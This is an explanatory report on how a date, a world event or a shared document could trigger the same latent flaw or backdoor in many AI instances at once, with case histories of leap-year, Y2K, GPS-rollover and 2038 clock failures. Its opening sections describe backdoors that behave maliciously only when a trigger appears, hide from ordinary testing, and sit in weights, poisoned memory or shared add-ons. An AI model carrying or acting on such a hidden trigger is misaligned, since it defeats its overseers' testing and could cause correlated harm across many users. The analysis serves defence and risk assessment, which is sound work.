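# Dates, world events and shared inputs as triggers that act on many AI instances at once

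## How one stimulus can affect many instances of a model at once

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets during training. Companies then run the same model many times over. One running copy, with its own conversation or task, is an *instance*. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe is using one, and the software agent that sorts a firm's invoices overnight is another. ("Copy" is a little loose, since one server can hold the weights in memory and work on many conversations side by side, but each conversation still has its own input and output.)

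Instances of one model share its weights, so they share its flaws. Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that the model file for each of the company's Claude models never changes after launch, and that every part of the serving system loads that same file and runs the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Shared flaws usually do little visible damage because instances receive different inputs, so their errors occur at different times. But many instances can fail within a short time if a calendar date, a major news event or a page that many systems read triggers the same flaw in all of them.

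Different models also share some of their errors. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete. Two instances of a single model, by contrast, have identical weights.

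### How a date, an event or a page gets into the input

A model's weights don't keep track of the current date, so the model has to infer it from its input or guess. In many deployments, the surrounding software supplies the date, usually in the *system prompt*, which is text that the operator or the software puts before the user's message. This is often automatic. A *chat template*, which is code shipped with the model to format each request, can insert the date.

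*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examines the templates of six openly available models from five vendors. All six print a date. Five take it from the host machine's clock when a request is made, and the sixth, Llama 3.1's, prints 26 July 2024 unless the serving software passes it another date. The same code formats ordinary chats and requests from *agents*, models that act through software tools. The templates for IBM's Granite and for Mistral's model put the date in a default system message, so an operator who writes a different system message removes it. Six models are a small sample, and outsiders mostly cannot inspect what a commercial service adds on its own servers. But where a template reads the clock, every instance's input changes at midnight without anyone deciding to change it. Machines set to universal time switch together, while those on local time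 switch over the 26 hours it takes a new date to reach every time zone.

A news event reaches instances less directly. If it happened after training, the weights contain nothing about it, so the information comes from users' questions, from search results that the software adds to the input, and from *tool output*, the text returned when an agent checks a share price, a flight or an inbox. Two instances will usually receive differently worded information about the same event.

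If a thousand agents open the same web page, all of their inputs can contain the same passage, word for word. How many agents can open the page depends on the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, credentials and permissions. The harness also limits what a faulty output can do. With the same fault, an instance that can only write text to one person may give a bad answer, while an instance with write access to a company's storage may delete files.

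### The two conditions for simultaneous failure

Nuclear engineers worked on the general problem long before language models existed. A reactor's protection system has several redundant channels, so that if one fails, the others can still shut the reactor down. This redundancy is of little use if all the channels run the same faulty program, because they can fail together. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report on instrumentation and control (I&C), *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), such a failure requires the same fault in multiple components and an event that triggers it. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe the conditions slightly differently, as a shared failure cause and a "coupling mechanism" that ties the components together. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a well-known case. Two guidance units ran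 in parallel with identical hardware and software, and both shut down because a number grew too large for the space reserved for it, the backup slightly before the one in use.

For language models, the shared fault is a *latent flaw*, a defect or harmful tendency that stays inactive under ordinary inputs. *Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015) describes the same property in reactor software, where a fault from any stage of design can go undetected until operating conditions activate it. The input or condition that activates the flaw is the *trigger*, and a trigger that reaches many instances within a short time is a *synchronizing trigger*.

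Whether failures count as simultaneous depends on how fast people can respond. The IAEA counts failures as concurrent if the time between them is too short for repair or recovery. Suppose a page causes a fault in agents that read it over three days. By this standard, the page is a simultaneous trigger for an operator who needs a week to find the fault, but may not be for one who needs an hour.

Two quantities turn the conditions into a number. *Reach* is the share of instances that receive the trigger within a given time. The *activation rate* is the share of those receiving it that then show the flawed behaviour. With N instances, reach r and activation rate a, the expected number of failures is

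N × r × a

and it falls to zero if either factor does. The activation rate can be low even though all the instances have the same flaw. Each has a different conversation in front of it, and operators commonly let the software choose each next word partly at random. Conventional programs are stricter in this respect: the IAEA expects identical software modules to give identical responses to identical inputs.

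The formula does not require the instances to communicate. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, makes this point about deliberate attacks, which can reach a whole population through a commonly distributed model or a broadcast message without any agent passing anything to another. A simultaneous failure can therefore look coordinated from outside even when the instances did not coordinate.

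Latent flaws can arise by accident. Every model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and each month the inputs it receives in use come from further past that date. This is one form of *distribution shift*, a change in a model's inputs compared with those it was trained or tested on. Shift need not cause errors, but it means the model is handling kinds of input on which nobody has checked it. The IAEA expects that if a system fails after passing its tests and entering service, it will fail on a sequence of inputs that had not occurred in testing or earlier operation.

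Other flaws are deliberate. A *backdoor* is a conditional behaviour that someone trains or places into a system and that stays inactive until its trigger appears. Matsuoka writes it as a rule with two branches. Let T be a test on everything the system has in front of it (the user's input, retrieved documents, stored memory, the state of the harness). Then

behaviour = malicious policy if T = 1, ordinary policy if T = 0.

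Tests with T = 0 will show only the ordinary policy, no matter how many are run. The rule can be stored in the weights, but it can also be in a poisoned memory record or an add-on that many agents load, so instances can share a backdoor even when their weights are clean.

### Who can foresee a trigger, and who can choose it

Dates are predictable. The IAEA's list of triggering mechanisms includes 29 February and the change to and from daylight saving time. The process computers at a New Zealand aluminium smelter all stopped together at the end of 1996, a leap year. A tester can set a clock forward and run a model as if it were 2028. A decade has only about 3,650 dates, so a tester could try them all on a modest set of tasks, though that set would be far too small to represent everything users ask. Nobody can postpone a date, but a person can choose which one to build into a backdoor, and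 someone who controls a machine's clock can give it a false date. Zahran and colleagues consider control of the clock to be of limited use to an attacker, because it usually comes with broader access anyway.

World events are harder to defend against. The dates of elections and sports finals are known in advance but their outcomes are not, and for wars, epidemics and bank failures, usually neither is known. A tester can write imitation news reports and see how a model responds, but can't cover every possible event, and the events that matter most may be those least like anything in the training data. Very few people can cause a major event, and hardly any would do so to trigger a software flaw. An attacker could instead build a backdoor that a type of event would trigger and wait, without knowing when such an event would happen.

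Documents favor the writer over the defender. Anyone can publish a page, send an email or post to a public code repository, choosing the wording and roughly the time, and a defender cannot foresee the text. But it is harder to reach many instances with a document than with a date, because any software that reads a clock gets the date, while a page has to turn up in searches or inboxes before any instance processes it. Operators can also partly block documents by restricting what the harness lets in.

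These differences affect which defence is worth trying. Rehearsal suits dates because testers can know the trigger beforehand. Because it works poorly for documents, operators gain more there by limiting how many instances read the same unvetted text or what those instances can do after reading it.

### Equal totals, different worst days

The harm from a flaw depends on both the number of failures and their timing. Suppose two companies each run 100,000 instances for ten years (the figures are invented). At the first, each instance has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each day, so about one instance fails per day. At the second, the only failures come on a single date, when a latent flaw becomes active in 3.65% of the instances. Each company has about 3,650 failures in total, but the second has them all on one day.

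| | Independent random failures | One date flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in ten years | about 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Average per day | 1 | 1 |
| Likely worst day | 6 | 3,650 |
| Time to clear the worst day at 20 incidents a day | less than a day | about 182 days |

Both totals are 3,650 failures. A daily failure chance of 1 in 100,000 across 100,000 instances gives an average of one failure a day for 3,650 days, while the date flaw makes 3.65% of the 100,000 instances fail and leaves more than 96% unaffected. The date flaw might have a reach of 100% and an activation rate of 3.65%, or a reach of 50% and an activation rate of 7.3%.

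A response team that can handle 20 incidents a day copes with the random failures easily. Their daily number follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the standard description of rare independent events, and the chance of ten or more on a given day is

P(X ≥ 10) = 1 − e⁻¹ × (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/9!) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in nine million. The same team faced with the date flaw needs half a year, and after three months about half of the incidents are still open. That figure assumes each incident needs separate work. A common cause sometimes allows a common repair, and one corrected template could stop the flaw everywhere within hours. It would not bring back files that agents had already deleted.

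Someone who followed a single instance could not tell the two companies apart, because an instance at either one has an expected 0.0365 failures in ten years. The track record of the whole fleet can mislead. If the date falls in the tenth year, the company with the date flaw has no failures for the first nine years and looks safer than the other. This is one reason the IAEA doubts that the kind of failure statistics engineers collect for hardware are much use for software in safety systems. Software fails when a particular trigger activates a particular fault, rather than wearing out more or less at random as hardware does.

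### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether deployed AI systems have anything like the date flaw, and each has different strengths. The longest record comes from ordinary software, where date failures show that a clock can stop many machines at once. But those machines followed explicit rules about days and years, and a language model has no line of code for 29 February that a programmer could have got wrong. Observations of deployed models show what happens at real scale when the world changes, but they seldom include a comparison group, so the cause of a change in behaviour often remains uncertain.

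Controlled experiments can isolate the cause. Zahran and colleagues change only the date between runs, so any difference in the results can be attributed to it, though their six models have at most 24 billion weights each and their tasks are benchmark questions. Experiments with backdoors establish that a trigger can work in a model the researchers prepared themselves, but not how many models in use contain a backdoor. Threat models list all the conditions that would have to occur together for large-scale harm, without estimating how often that would happen. Tests of defences measure success against flaws the testers already knew about.

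Matsuoka cautions against adding these findings together, because evidence for every link in a chain shows only that each link is feasible. It doesn't show that the whole chain has ever occurred, or that a probability measured for one link stays the same when the others are attached. For example, an activation rate from a small model answering quiz questions may be quite wrong for a larger model with a company's credentials. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident that ran the whole way from a dormant rule to correlated destruction by many agents.

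## Leap-year and two-digit-year failures in ordinary software

Engineers have explained a few of the date failures in ordinary software step by step, and two defects recur. Some code mishandles leap years, and some keeps only the last two digits of the year.

### How the two defects work

A leap year has a 29 February and therefore 366 days, and either fact can break a program. The first breaks code that finds a date one year ahead by adding one to the year:

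```
expiry = same day, same month, year + 1

28 February 2012  ->  28 February 2013
29 February 2012  ->  29 February 2013   (no such date)
```

Code that calculates a future date by changing only the year works on 1,460 of every 1,461 days. On 29 February it can produce a date that doesn't exist, and the result depends on the code that receives it. *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 2000), a survey of computer failures, describes a Prime Computer program that failed at midnight on leap day 1992, probably while setting the expiry date on a tape label. On 29 February 2000, Bulgaria's passport computers could not issue ten-year passports because 2010 would have no such day, according to Nextgov's *Computers leap last hurdle* (2000).

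The second fact breaks code that assumes a year has at most 365 days:

```
if day_of_year > 365: report an error and stop
```

Software that assumes every year has 365 days runs normally in a leap year until the end of 30 December, the 365th day. *Happy Leap Day!* (Gergely, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Zune music player, which stopped working on 31 December 2008 when a leap-year bug sent it into an endless loop.

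Two-digit years date from a time when memory was scarce. Programmers saved space by writing 1999 as 99, as the New Zealand news site Scoop explains. The trouble comes when a program compares two years on either side of the century:

```
play the news bulletin with the highest year

1999 -> 99,  2000 -> 00
99 > 00, so the 1999 bulletin still counts as the newest
```

On 1 January 2000, an automated radio station in New Zealand repeated the previous night's 11 p.m. news every hour. RISKS Digest (2000), an online forum moderated by Neumann, attributed the fault to a comparison of two-digit years.

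The two-digit defect had been causing errors for years by then. In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota received an invitation to kindergarten because the software kept only the "88" of her birth year. Such errors turned up one at a time, when a program mishandled a particular person's record. The change from 99 to 00 would instead trigger the defect in a great many programs on the same night.

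### The smelter shutdowns of December 1996

At midnight one night at the end of 1996, all 660 process-control computers at the Tiwai Point aluminium smelter in New Zealand hung at once. The computers regulated the temperature inside the smelter's cells, and production stopped in every potline, or row of cells. The general manager, David Brewer, blamed a program that could not handle the 366th day of the year, according to a 1997 New Zealand Press Association report that Gergely reprints.

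Staff worked the potlines by hand through the night while they looked for the cause, and they restored normal production by mid-afternoon. By then five cells had overheated beyond repair, and replacing them would cost more than NZ$1 million. Two hours after Tiwai Point stopped, the Bell Bay smelter in Tasmania had the same failure. Computer staff at Comalco, the company behind Bell Bay, had written the program that both plants ran.

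Accounts differ on which midnight it was. The press agency put the failure at "midnight on New Year's Eve", which many readers would take to mean the end of 31 December. Gifford (2000), in *Y2K monitor has its final fling today*, dates it to midnight on 30 December, and Gergely to the first seconds of the 31st. The earlier midnight fits Brewer's explanation better, because 31 December was day 366 of 1996 and a program with no day 366 should fail as that day begins. This isn't quite proof, since some leap-year bugs appear only after the year ends. Cash machines at two New Zealand banks failed in the first hours of 1993 for that reason.

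In the earlier formula, reach and activation rate were both 100%, so the number of failures equalled the number of computers. Some cells overheated because nothing was regulating them once the computers stopped, even though no computer had sent a harmful command. Staff could still run the plant by hand, which probably kept the loss down to five cells.

### How time zones stagger a failure

The two smelters failed at the same local time, but two hours apart because New Zealand is two hours ahead of Tasmania. When a flaw depends on local time, places further west get a warning, but it helps only if someone diagnoses the flaw before their own systems fail. The diagnosis at Tiwai Point took until the afternoon, too late to help Bell Bay.

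Neumann has collected cases in which the warning did help. On 1 November 1992, clocks in Tandem CLX computers failed at 3 p.m. in New Zealand, taking down a bank's cash machines and shop payment terminals. The failure recurred in one time zone after another for four hours. Tandem then found the fault in low-level clock code and released a fix before 3 p.m. reached Europe. Some sites in between had avoided the fault by moving their clocks past 3 p.m., and others by setting them back two years. For the cash machines that failed at New Year 1993, the manufacturer, NCR, produced a repair fairly quickly, which limited the trouble further west. Users of the Michigan Terminal System, a mainframe operating system, fared worse in November 1989. A day counter overflowed at Newcastle in England, and five hours later installations on the American east coast went down, followed by others across the country.

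By the IAEA's standard, Bell Bay's failure was concurrent with Tiwai Point's because two hours was too short for a repair, while Tandem's European customers had enough time to avoid the failure. By late 1999, some people planned to rely on such a delay. Neumann's list of news items includes Indonesia's intention to see what went wrong in New Zealand at the new year and then fix it quickly. Such a plan can't help New Zealand, and it fails everywhere if the software runs on universal time.

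### Several petrol brands, one payment supplier

On 29 February 2024, drivers across New Zealand couldn't pay by card at self-service petrol pumps. Gower (2024), in *February 29*, lists Allied Petroleum, Gull, Z, Waitomo and BP's truck stops among those affected. These brands compete, but Gull's spokesman said their terminals came from one supplier, Invenco, whose chief executive confirmed a leap-year fault. Drivers who switched to a rival station therefore often encountered the same software.

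The outage lasted more than ten hours. Invenco was testing a possible fix around midday, but the terminals didn't come back until about 7 p.m., so much of the delay came after engineers had that fix. Payment apps and indoor terminals still worked, so unstaffed stations were the worst affected. Code of Matt's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) adds that the corrected software went out to Invenco's terminals worldwide, so the flaw may have been present in other countries.

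Gergely describes several other failures from the same day. A large Swedish supermarket chain could not take card payments, the Colombian airline Avianca printed the wrong date on tickets, and police in four Japanese prefectures had trouble issuing driving licences. There is no sign that these systems shared code with one another or with the pumps. A date can therefore trigger unrelated flaws at the same time.

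Much of the software that failed was also new. A rally game released in November 2023 crashed, and a smartwatch from March of that year showed the wrong date. The owner of one Allied station said his terminals' system had arrived the year before. None of these products had previously been in use on a leap day. Neumann had already complained in the 1990s that after each leap year programmers have four more years to write new software with the old bugs.

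### How one wrong date spread through Microsoft's cloud in 2012

Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) traces that day's outage of its cloud service, then called Windows Azure, to the "year + 1" error. The service let customers run *virtual machines*, programs that imitate whole computers so that several can share one physical server.

Every virtual machine contained a program called the guest agent, which exchanged messages with a host agent on the physical server. When a new virtual machine started, its guest agent first created a certificate, valid for one year, so that the host agent could send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. On 29 February 2012 the guest agent set the end date to 29 February 2013. Because that date does not exist, certificate creation failed, and the guest agent shut down.

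The host agent received no error message, so it waited 25 minutes and restarted the virtual machine. After three failed attempts with a freshly installed machine, it reported a hardware fault, because it was designed to treat the lack of an error message as a sign that the software was not at fault. The software managing the *cluster*, a group of about 1,000 servers, then took the supposedly broken server out of service and restarted its virtual machines on healthy ones. But each restart required a new certificate, which failed in the same way, and 75 minutes later the healthy server was reported as faulty too. A routine that Microsoft had built to recover from broken hardware was spreading a software fault from server to server. The spread stopped only because automatic restarts and updates ceased once a cluster exceeded its limit on faulty servers.

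| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February, 00:00 | Guest agents in new virtual machines start to fail |
| 01:15 | Clusters in the middle of an update reach their limit of faulty servers |
| 02:38 | Developers identify the bug |
| 02:55 | Microsoft disables service management worldwide |
| 10:11 | The fix works in a first production cluster and goes out to the others |
| 10:47 | A faulty repair cuts off seven clusters from the network |
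| 13:23 | Most clusters have service management again |
| 16:00 | The seven clusters are largely working |
| 1 March, 10:15 | Microsoft reports all services healthy |

The failures began at midnight universal time, so they started in every region at once, without warning. Most virtual machines kept running because, although old and new versions of the guest agent both had the bug, only machines that started up that day had to create a certificate. An early figure from Microsoft, given during the outage, put the share of affected hosted services below 3.8%, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Azure Suffering Major Outage* (2012). The date reached every machine, but the flaw stayed inactive in most of them because triggering it also required a restart. Clusters in the middle of an update were constantly restarting machines, so they reached the limit as soon as the 75 minutes were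 up.

The worldwide part of the outage resulted from Microsoft's decision to disable service management, which it had never done before. It did so to stop customers from making things worse for themselves. Customers everywhere could no longer deploy, resize or update their applications, but applications already running could continue.

Seven clusters had only just begun their update and were running a mixture of software versions. Engineers then prepared a package for them that combined an older host agent with a networking component meant for the newer one. They checked on one server that virtual machines would start, but not that they could reach the network. Azure normally applied updates in stages over many hours, but this one went to every server in the seven clusters at once. Every virtual machine there lost its network connection, including those the leap-day bug had not affected.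 Applications elsewhere that depended on services in those clusters then failed as well. After a simultaneous failure, operators are under pressure to repair everything at once, and an error in the repair can then become a second common cause of failure.

### The turn of the century

Fears about 1 January 2000 (Y2K) went well beyond payment terminals. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls predictions that power and water supplies would fail and that bank account records would vanish, erasing savings and debts. Before 1999, Clement, labour editor of *The Independent*, reported safety experts' warnings that computer failures could endanger lives on eight other dates, including the leap day of 2000.

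Worldwide spending on Year 2000 preparations is hard to establish. Neumann cites a widely quoted estimate of $300 to $600 billion from the consultancy Gartner Group, which later rose above a trillion. He also gives $30 billion for the US government and $100 million for an average Fortune 500 company. These figures are forecasts made before the event, not records of actual spending. Predictions of the damage varied even more. According to Wikipedia's *Year 2000 problem*, individual companies' estimates of the global figure ranged from $400 million to $600 billion.

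Little of consequence happened on the night itself. The New Zealand Herald (2000) reported that seven American nuclear reactors had minor faults that did not affect their safety systems, a Japanese plant lost a display of radiation data, and Wells Fargo sent out notices dated 1 January 1900. The newspaper also blamed the bug for the loss of American spy-satellite data, but Neumann attributes the loss to a human mistake during work to prevent such failures. Deseret News (2000) reported that a US Senate committee later counted more than 250 failures in some 75 countries and judged that none had caused serious disruption.

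Eight weeks later, the leap day in 2000 posed another problem. Years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400, as 2000 is. Programmers who knew the rule about centuries but not its exception got 2000 wrong, while those who knew only that every fourth year is a leap year got it right by luck. The effects were again mild. Japan's Meteorological Agency found false rainfall readings at 43 of its 1,300 ground stations, and up to 4,000 payment terminals in New Zealand may have had trouble. The Jakarta stock exchange stayed closed as a precaution.

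#### Did the repairs work, or was the threat overstated?

The best evidence for the repairs comes from systems that failed in tests before 2000. When Hawaiian Electric tried the new date on its system, "it just stopped working", an analyst said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug*. He thought some customers could have lost power and others could have received it at a higher frequency, which might have blown up some equipment. Other programs failed early because they handled future dates. One at the glassmaker Corning aborted when staff entered contracts that expired in 2000, and took several weeks to fix. These early failures also spread the problem over several years, so organisations had already dealt with part of it by the start of 2000. In *Good Work Pays Off* (2000), New Zealand's official Y2K Readiness Commission credited earlier testing for the quiet leap day,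 but it was not a neutral judge of its own campaign.

The commission's technical adviser, John Good, was more even-handed. He told Gifford that people had done the work, but also that problems in control systems "turned out, once we started looking, to be very low". His second remark is good evidence that the threat was overstated. If engineers found few faults when they inspected these systems, repairs cannot explain the low number. Fears of blackouts and dry taps came largely from the expectation that control systems would fail.

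Sceptics can also point to countries that seemed to be doing little to prepare. In the late 1990s Neumann found the reports from many countries discouraging, and he warned that official fixes might not reach users of pirated software in China and Russia. The CIA expected serious problems around the globe, but the Senate committee's count included no serious disruption anywhere. This argument is weaker if those countries depended less on computers than the United States did, or had in fact repaired them. A country with fewer computers in its power stations is less exposed to date failures, and some places may have received corrected software from foreign suppliers. Deseret News gives the committee's total but doesn't compare failures with the repairs each country had made, which would settle the matter.

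Nobody ran a worldwide repair campaign for other leap days, so they give a rough idea of what happens without one. The leap days of 1992, 1996, 2012 and 2024 caused local stoppages, some of them expensive, but no general breakdown. Leaving two-digit years unrepaired in 2000 could still have been a good deal worse than an ordinary leap day, because software commonly stored dates that way.

Both readings seem partly right. Billing, banking and other record-keeping software contained many real faults, and repairing them prevented a lot of trouble. The more frightening predictions assumed that control systems had faults at a similar rate, but in New Zealand at least they did not. None of this shows how much of the spending was necessary. Some of the work also caused damage. An upgrade at London Electricity left 2,000 customers without power for days, and a test in Los Angeles released sewage.

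### Why the cases give no failure rate

The failure at Tiwai Point shows that a date can stop hundreds of machines at the same moment. It is much harder to say how often software contains such a flaw. Neumann and Code of Matt list failures but not programs that got through the date safely, so their lists alone make date flaws look more damaging than they usually are. The lists also miss failures that companies kept quiet. Good said that every firm he knew of with a date-related failure had concealed it, and his commission had to make its survey anonymous to get honest answers.

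Only a few cases include the total needed to work out what share failed. All 660 computers failed at Tiwai Point, while the false rainfall readings came from about 3% of Japan's stations, and Azure's early figure was under 4% of services. Averaging these shares would be meaningless because each comes from a system already known to have failed.

Computers running the same operating system don't always fail together. At midnight on 28 February 1999, every editorial computer at *The New Zealand Herald* locked up, showing the date as 29 February, though 1999 was not a leap year. Barton (1999), in *Y2K*, reports that the machines had recently been extensively upgraded for 2000. Other New Zealand sites with the same IBM operating system had no trouble that night, IBM had never seen the problem, and nobody could explain it.

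Flaws that do no harm are the hardest to count. An Azure virtual machine that ran through 29 February 2012 without a restart worked normally all day, even though its guest agent was faulty. Microsoft found the bug because other machines did restart. If none had, the bug could not have shown up in service until 29 February 2016.

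## Clock counters that overflow: GPS weeks, 2036 and 2038

Many machines store a date as a count of the seconds or weeks since some starting date, using a fixed number of *bits*, or binary digits. A counter with n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and after reaching the largest it starts again from the lowest. Engineers call this a *rollover*. Unlike leap-year faults, which come from programmers' mistakes about the calendar, a rollover can happen when the counter is working as designed.

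### When the counters run out

The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcast the time, and many networks set their clocks by it. The older civilian signal gives the date as a 10-bit week number, which runs from 0 to 1,023:

2¹⁰ = 1,024 weeks = 7,168 days ≈ 19.6 years

The count began on 6 January 1980. It returned to zero on 22 August 1999 and 7 April 2019, and will do so again on 21 November 2038. These dates are in GPS time, which does not include leap seconds. By 2019 it was 18 seconds ahead of universal time (UTC), so that year's rollover came at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April. A broadcast of week 0 can mean January 1980, August 1999 or April 2019. The United States Naval Observatory's *GPS Week Number Rollover* leaves the receiving equipment to add the missing weeks.

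Computers that follow the convention of the Unix operating system count seconds from the start of 1970. Many hold the count in a signed 32-bit number, which uses one bit to mark whether the number is negative:

largest value = 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647 seconds
= 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds
→ 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038

One second later, the addition overflows into the sign bit. The computer then reads the count as −2,147,483,648, which is 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901. Some software goes back to 1970 instead.

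The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to fetch the time from a server, counts seconds from the start of 1900 as an unsigned 32-bit number. The count wraps to zero after 2³² seconds, a little over 136 years, on 7 February 2036. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* links the 2036 fault to older versions of the protocol's software. A computer that has roughly the right year can detect that the count has restarted, so the greater risk is to a device that starts up without a stored date.

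### What stopped in April 2019

The best-documented failure in April 2019 was in New York. The city ran its own wireless network, NYCWiN, for the police, the fire department and other agencies, and GPS receivers at the network's sites kept the radios synchronized. According to Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), a review that the city commissioned, the receivers lost their lock on the satellites after the rollover, but the sites kept running on stored time and position data. Although the rollover happened in a single instant, the sites went down one by one over several hours that night as the stored data expired.

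The network was not fully restored until 17 April, and about ten agencies were affected. According to Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network*, officials lost their connection to the traffic lights at 12,389 intersections and would not know that a light had stopped working unless someone reported it. About 40 police number-plate readers also stopped working. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the mayor said the episode had no serious impact.

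New York could have avoided this by updating the receivers' *firmware*, the software built into a device. The update was on sale before the rollover, and the Department of Homeland Security had issued a warning a year ahead. But a technician would have had to visit every site (the original plan had about 400), and Gartner found that nobody had presented this option to the city. The city was also trying to get rid of the network, and had asked its agencies to leave by June 2019, two months after the rollover.

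Elsewhere the failures were scattered. Australia's weather bureau, which normally launches 56 balloons a day from 38 places, stopped launching them on 8 April because of a fault in its receiving equipment, according to GPS World's *GPS week rollover grounds Aussie weather balloons*. Boeing said "a limited number of 787 airplanes" showed the wrong date, which kept them on the ground in China for a time. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, had told airlines beforehand that receivers built to the official specification should not have problems. Given how many devices use GPS, the great majority must have kept working.

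### Why some receivers fail on a different day

Some equipment failed months before or after 6 April, according to the US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover*. The reason lies in how a receiver fills in the missing weeks. It has to solve

true week = broadcast week + 1,024 × k

where the satellites supply the broadcast week and the receiver has to find k. A common solution is to store a reference week in the firmware, often from around the time when the manufacturer wrote it. The receiver then picks the k that puts the true week within the 1,024 weeks starting at the reference. This works for almost twenty years, wherever the satellites happen to be in their own cycle.

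Suppose the reference is week 1,500, which began on 5 October 2008. In April 2019 the satellites broadcast 0, which could mean week 0, 1,024 or 2,048. Only 2,048 falls between 1,500 and 2,523, so the receiver showed the right date and its owner noticed nothing. It will fail on 21 May 2028, when week 2,524 begins and the receiver's date jumps back to 5 October 2008.

Two products with reference weeks a year apart will fail a year apart. This spreads the damage out, and a manufacturer that sees one product fail has time to repair another. But owners have no well-publicised date to prepare for, since each product has its own and perhaps only the manufacturer knows it. Receivers of the same model with the same firmware will still fail on the same date.

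Software that processes GPS time can also fail on dates when the satellites' counter does not roll over. Older versions of GPSD, a program that passes the time from a GPS receiver to a computer, had a bug that on 24 October 2021 could set the clock back to March 2002, again a gap of 1,024 weeks. A corrected version came out on 21 September, so operators had about a month to install it.

### How one restarted clock disrupted a national phone network

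A rollover fault can appear when a device restarts, rather than on a date fixed by the calendar. On 8 July 2026 technicians at Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, replaced the chassis of a time server in Melbourne to fix its power supply. The server came back on at 2:50 a.m., and its GPS card, which lacked a firmware update for a known rollover fault, began sending the wrong date. Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026) reconstructs the sequence. iTnews' *Telstra broke its network with undocumented time fix* reports that the date went back to November 2006, and 1,024 weeks before the outage was 22 November 2006.

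As with the virtual machines in Microsoft's 2012 outage, the flaw took effect only after a restart. The card had been in use since October 2025, apparently with the right date, and reverted to 2006 when it reset.

The fault spread because of how networks share time. NTP servers are arranged in levels called *strata*. A server at stratum 1 reads a reference clock such as a GPS receiver, servers at stratum 2 take their time from stratum 1, and so on down. Telstra's 2010 design used three sources at the National Measurement Institute. Changes in 2020 let the company's servers take time from any source that looked stable, including machines that had got their time from those servers. When the Melbourne server kept losing its usual source in October 2025, engineers connected it to its GPS card, which raised it to stratum 1 without a recorded change to the design.

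Computers on the network accepted a date if most of their time sources agreed on it. This protects against one bad clock, but only if the sources are independent. Telstra's time sources had begun to copy one another in loops, so the wrong date spread until most of them had it. The reviewers note that not every machine failed, and that the effects varied with how each one handled the false date. In the terms defined earlier, the reach was large and the activation rate was well below 100%.

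Security certificates stopped working across the network because they are valid only between certain dates, according to CNA's *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony*. At about 4 a.m., the equipment that manages phones' connections began to reset, and the equipment still running could not carry the load. Another component wrote the wrong date into records for about 30,000 blocks of network addresses, which blocked access from those addresses even where there was capacity. Engineers needed a workaround during the outage and had to remove the bad records later. The outage affected 8.8 million users, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*. Trains and card payments also stopped. Telstra carried out 639 welfare checks on people who had tried to call the emergency number, and seven needed help, according to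 the University of Technology Sydney's *A timing glitch was behind Telstra's nationwide outage* (2026).

Telstra had received reminders about the firmware in 2020 and 2022, but judged the update irrelevant because it wasn't using the card at the time. Technicians considered the update again in January 2026 and reached the same conclusion, but by then the card had been running for about three months. Judging whether a dormant fault matters requires an accurate record of what the system currently does.

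### Where repairs for 2038 stand

The usual fix is to store the count of seconds in 64 bits, which won't overflow for hundreds of billions of years. *Epochalypse Now*, a guide from the security software vendor Kaspersky, describes in some detail who has done this.

| Kind of software | Already safe | Still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 64-bit Linux, current Apple systems, Windows versions from this century | 32-bit Linux older than version 5.6 (2020) |
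| File storage | NTFS, ZFS | ext2 and ext3; ext4 and XFS without the right settings |
| Databases | PostgreSQL's standard time types | MySQL's TIMESTAMP type |
| Programs | Most written in Java, Python or Go | Programs in C for 32-bit systems, until someone rebuilds them |

A computer whose operating system handles dates after January 2038 can therefore still run a database that can't record them, so someone has to check each layer separately.

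Routine updates or replacement will fix most ordinary computers. *Embedded* devices, the small computers inside pumps, lifts, door locks and routers, are harder to fix. According to Cimpanu (2025), in *The looming epochalypse*, some from the 1990s are still running, probably on their original software, and many have no way to receive an update. He adds that some have hardware too limited to handle a larger count, so their owners will have to replace them. This is probably true of the smallest devices, but not of all 32-bit hardware. Linux has kept 64-bit time on 32-bit processors since 2020, because these processors can handle a long number in two pieces. More often, the obstacle is likely to be that the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device or has no way to deliver new firmware to it.

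Factories are still making devices that will be in service in 2038. Cimpanu argues that governments should already require 64-bit time in new equipment. A requirement would not fix equipment installed before it took effect, but building in 64-bit time at the factory costs far less than visiting each site later, judging by New York's 400 radio sites.

### What the estimates of exposed devices rest on

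Two security researchers, Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, started the Epochalypse Project to draw attention to the overflows of 2036 and 2038. SecurityWeek reports that Umbelino has identified hundreds of thousands of devices on the internet that the 2038 fault may affect, including servers, industrial controllers and smart televisions.

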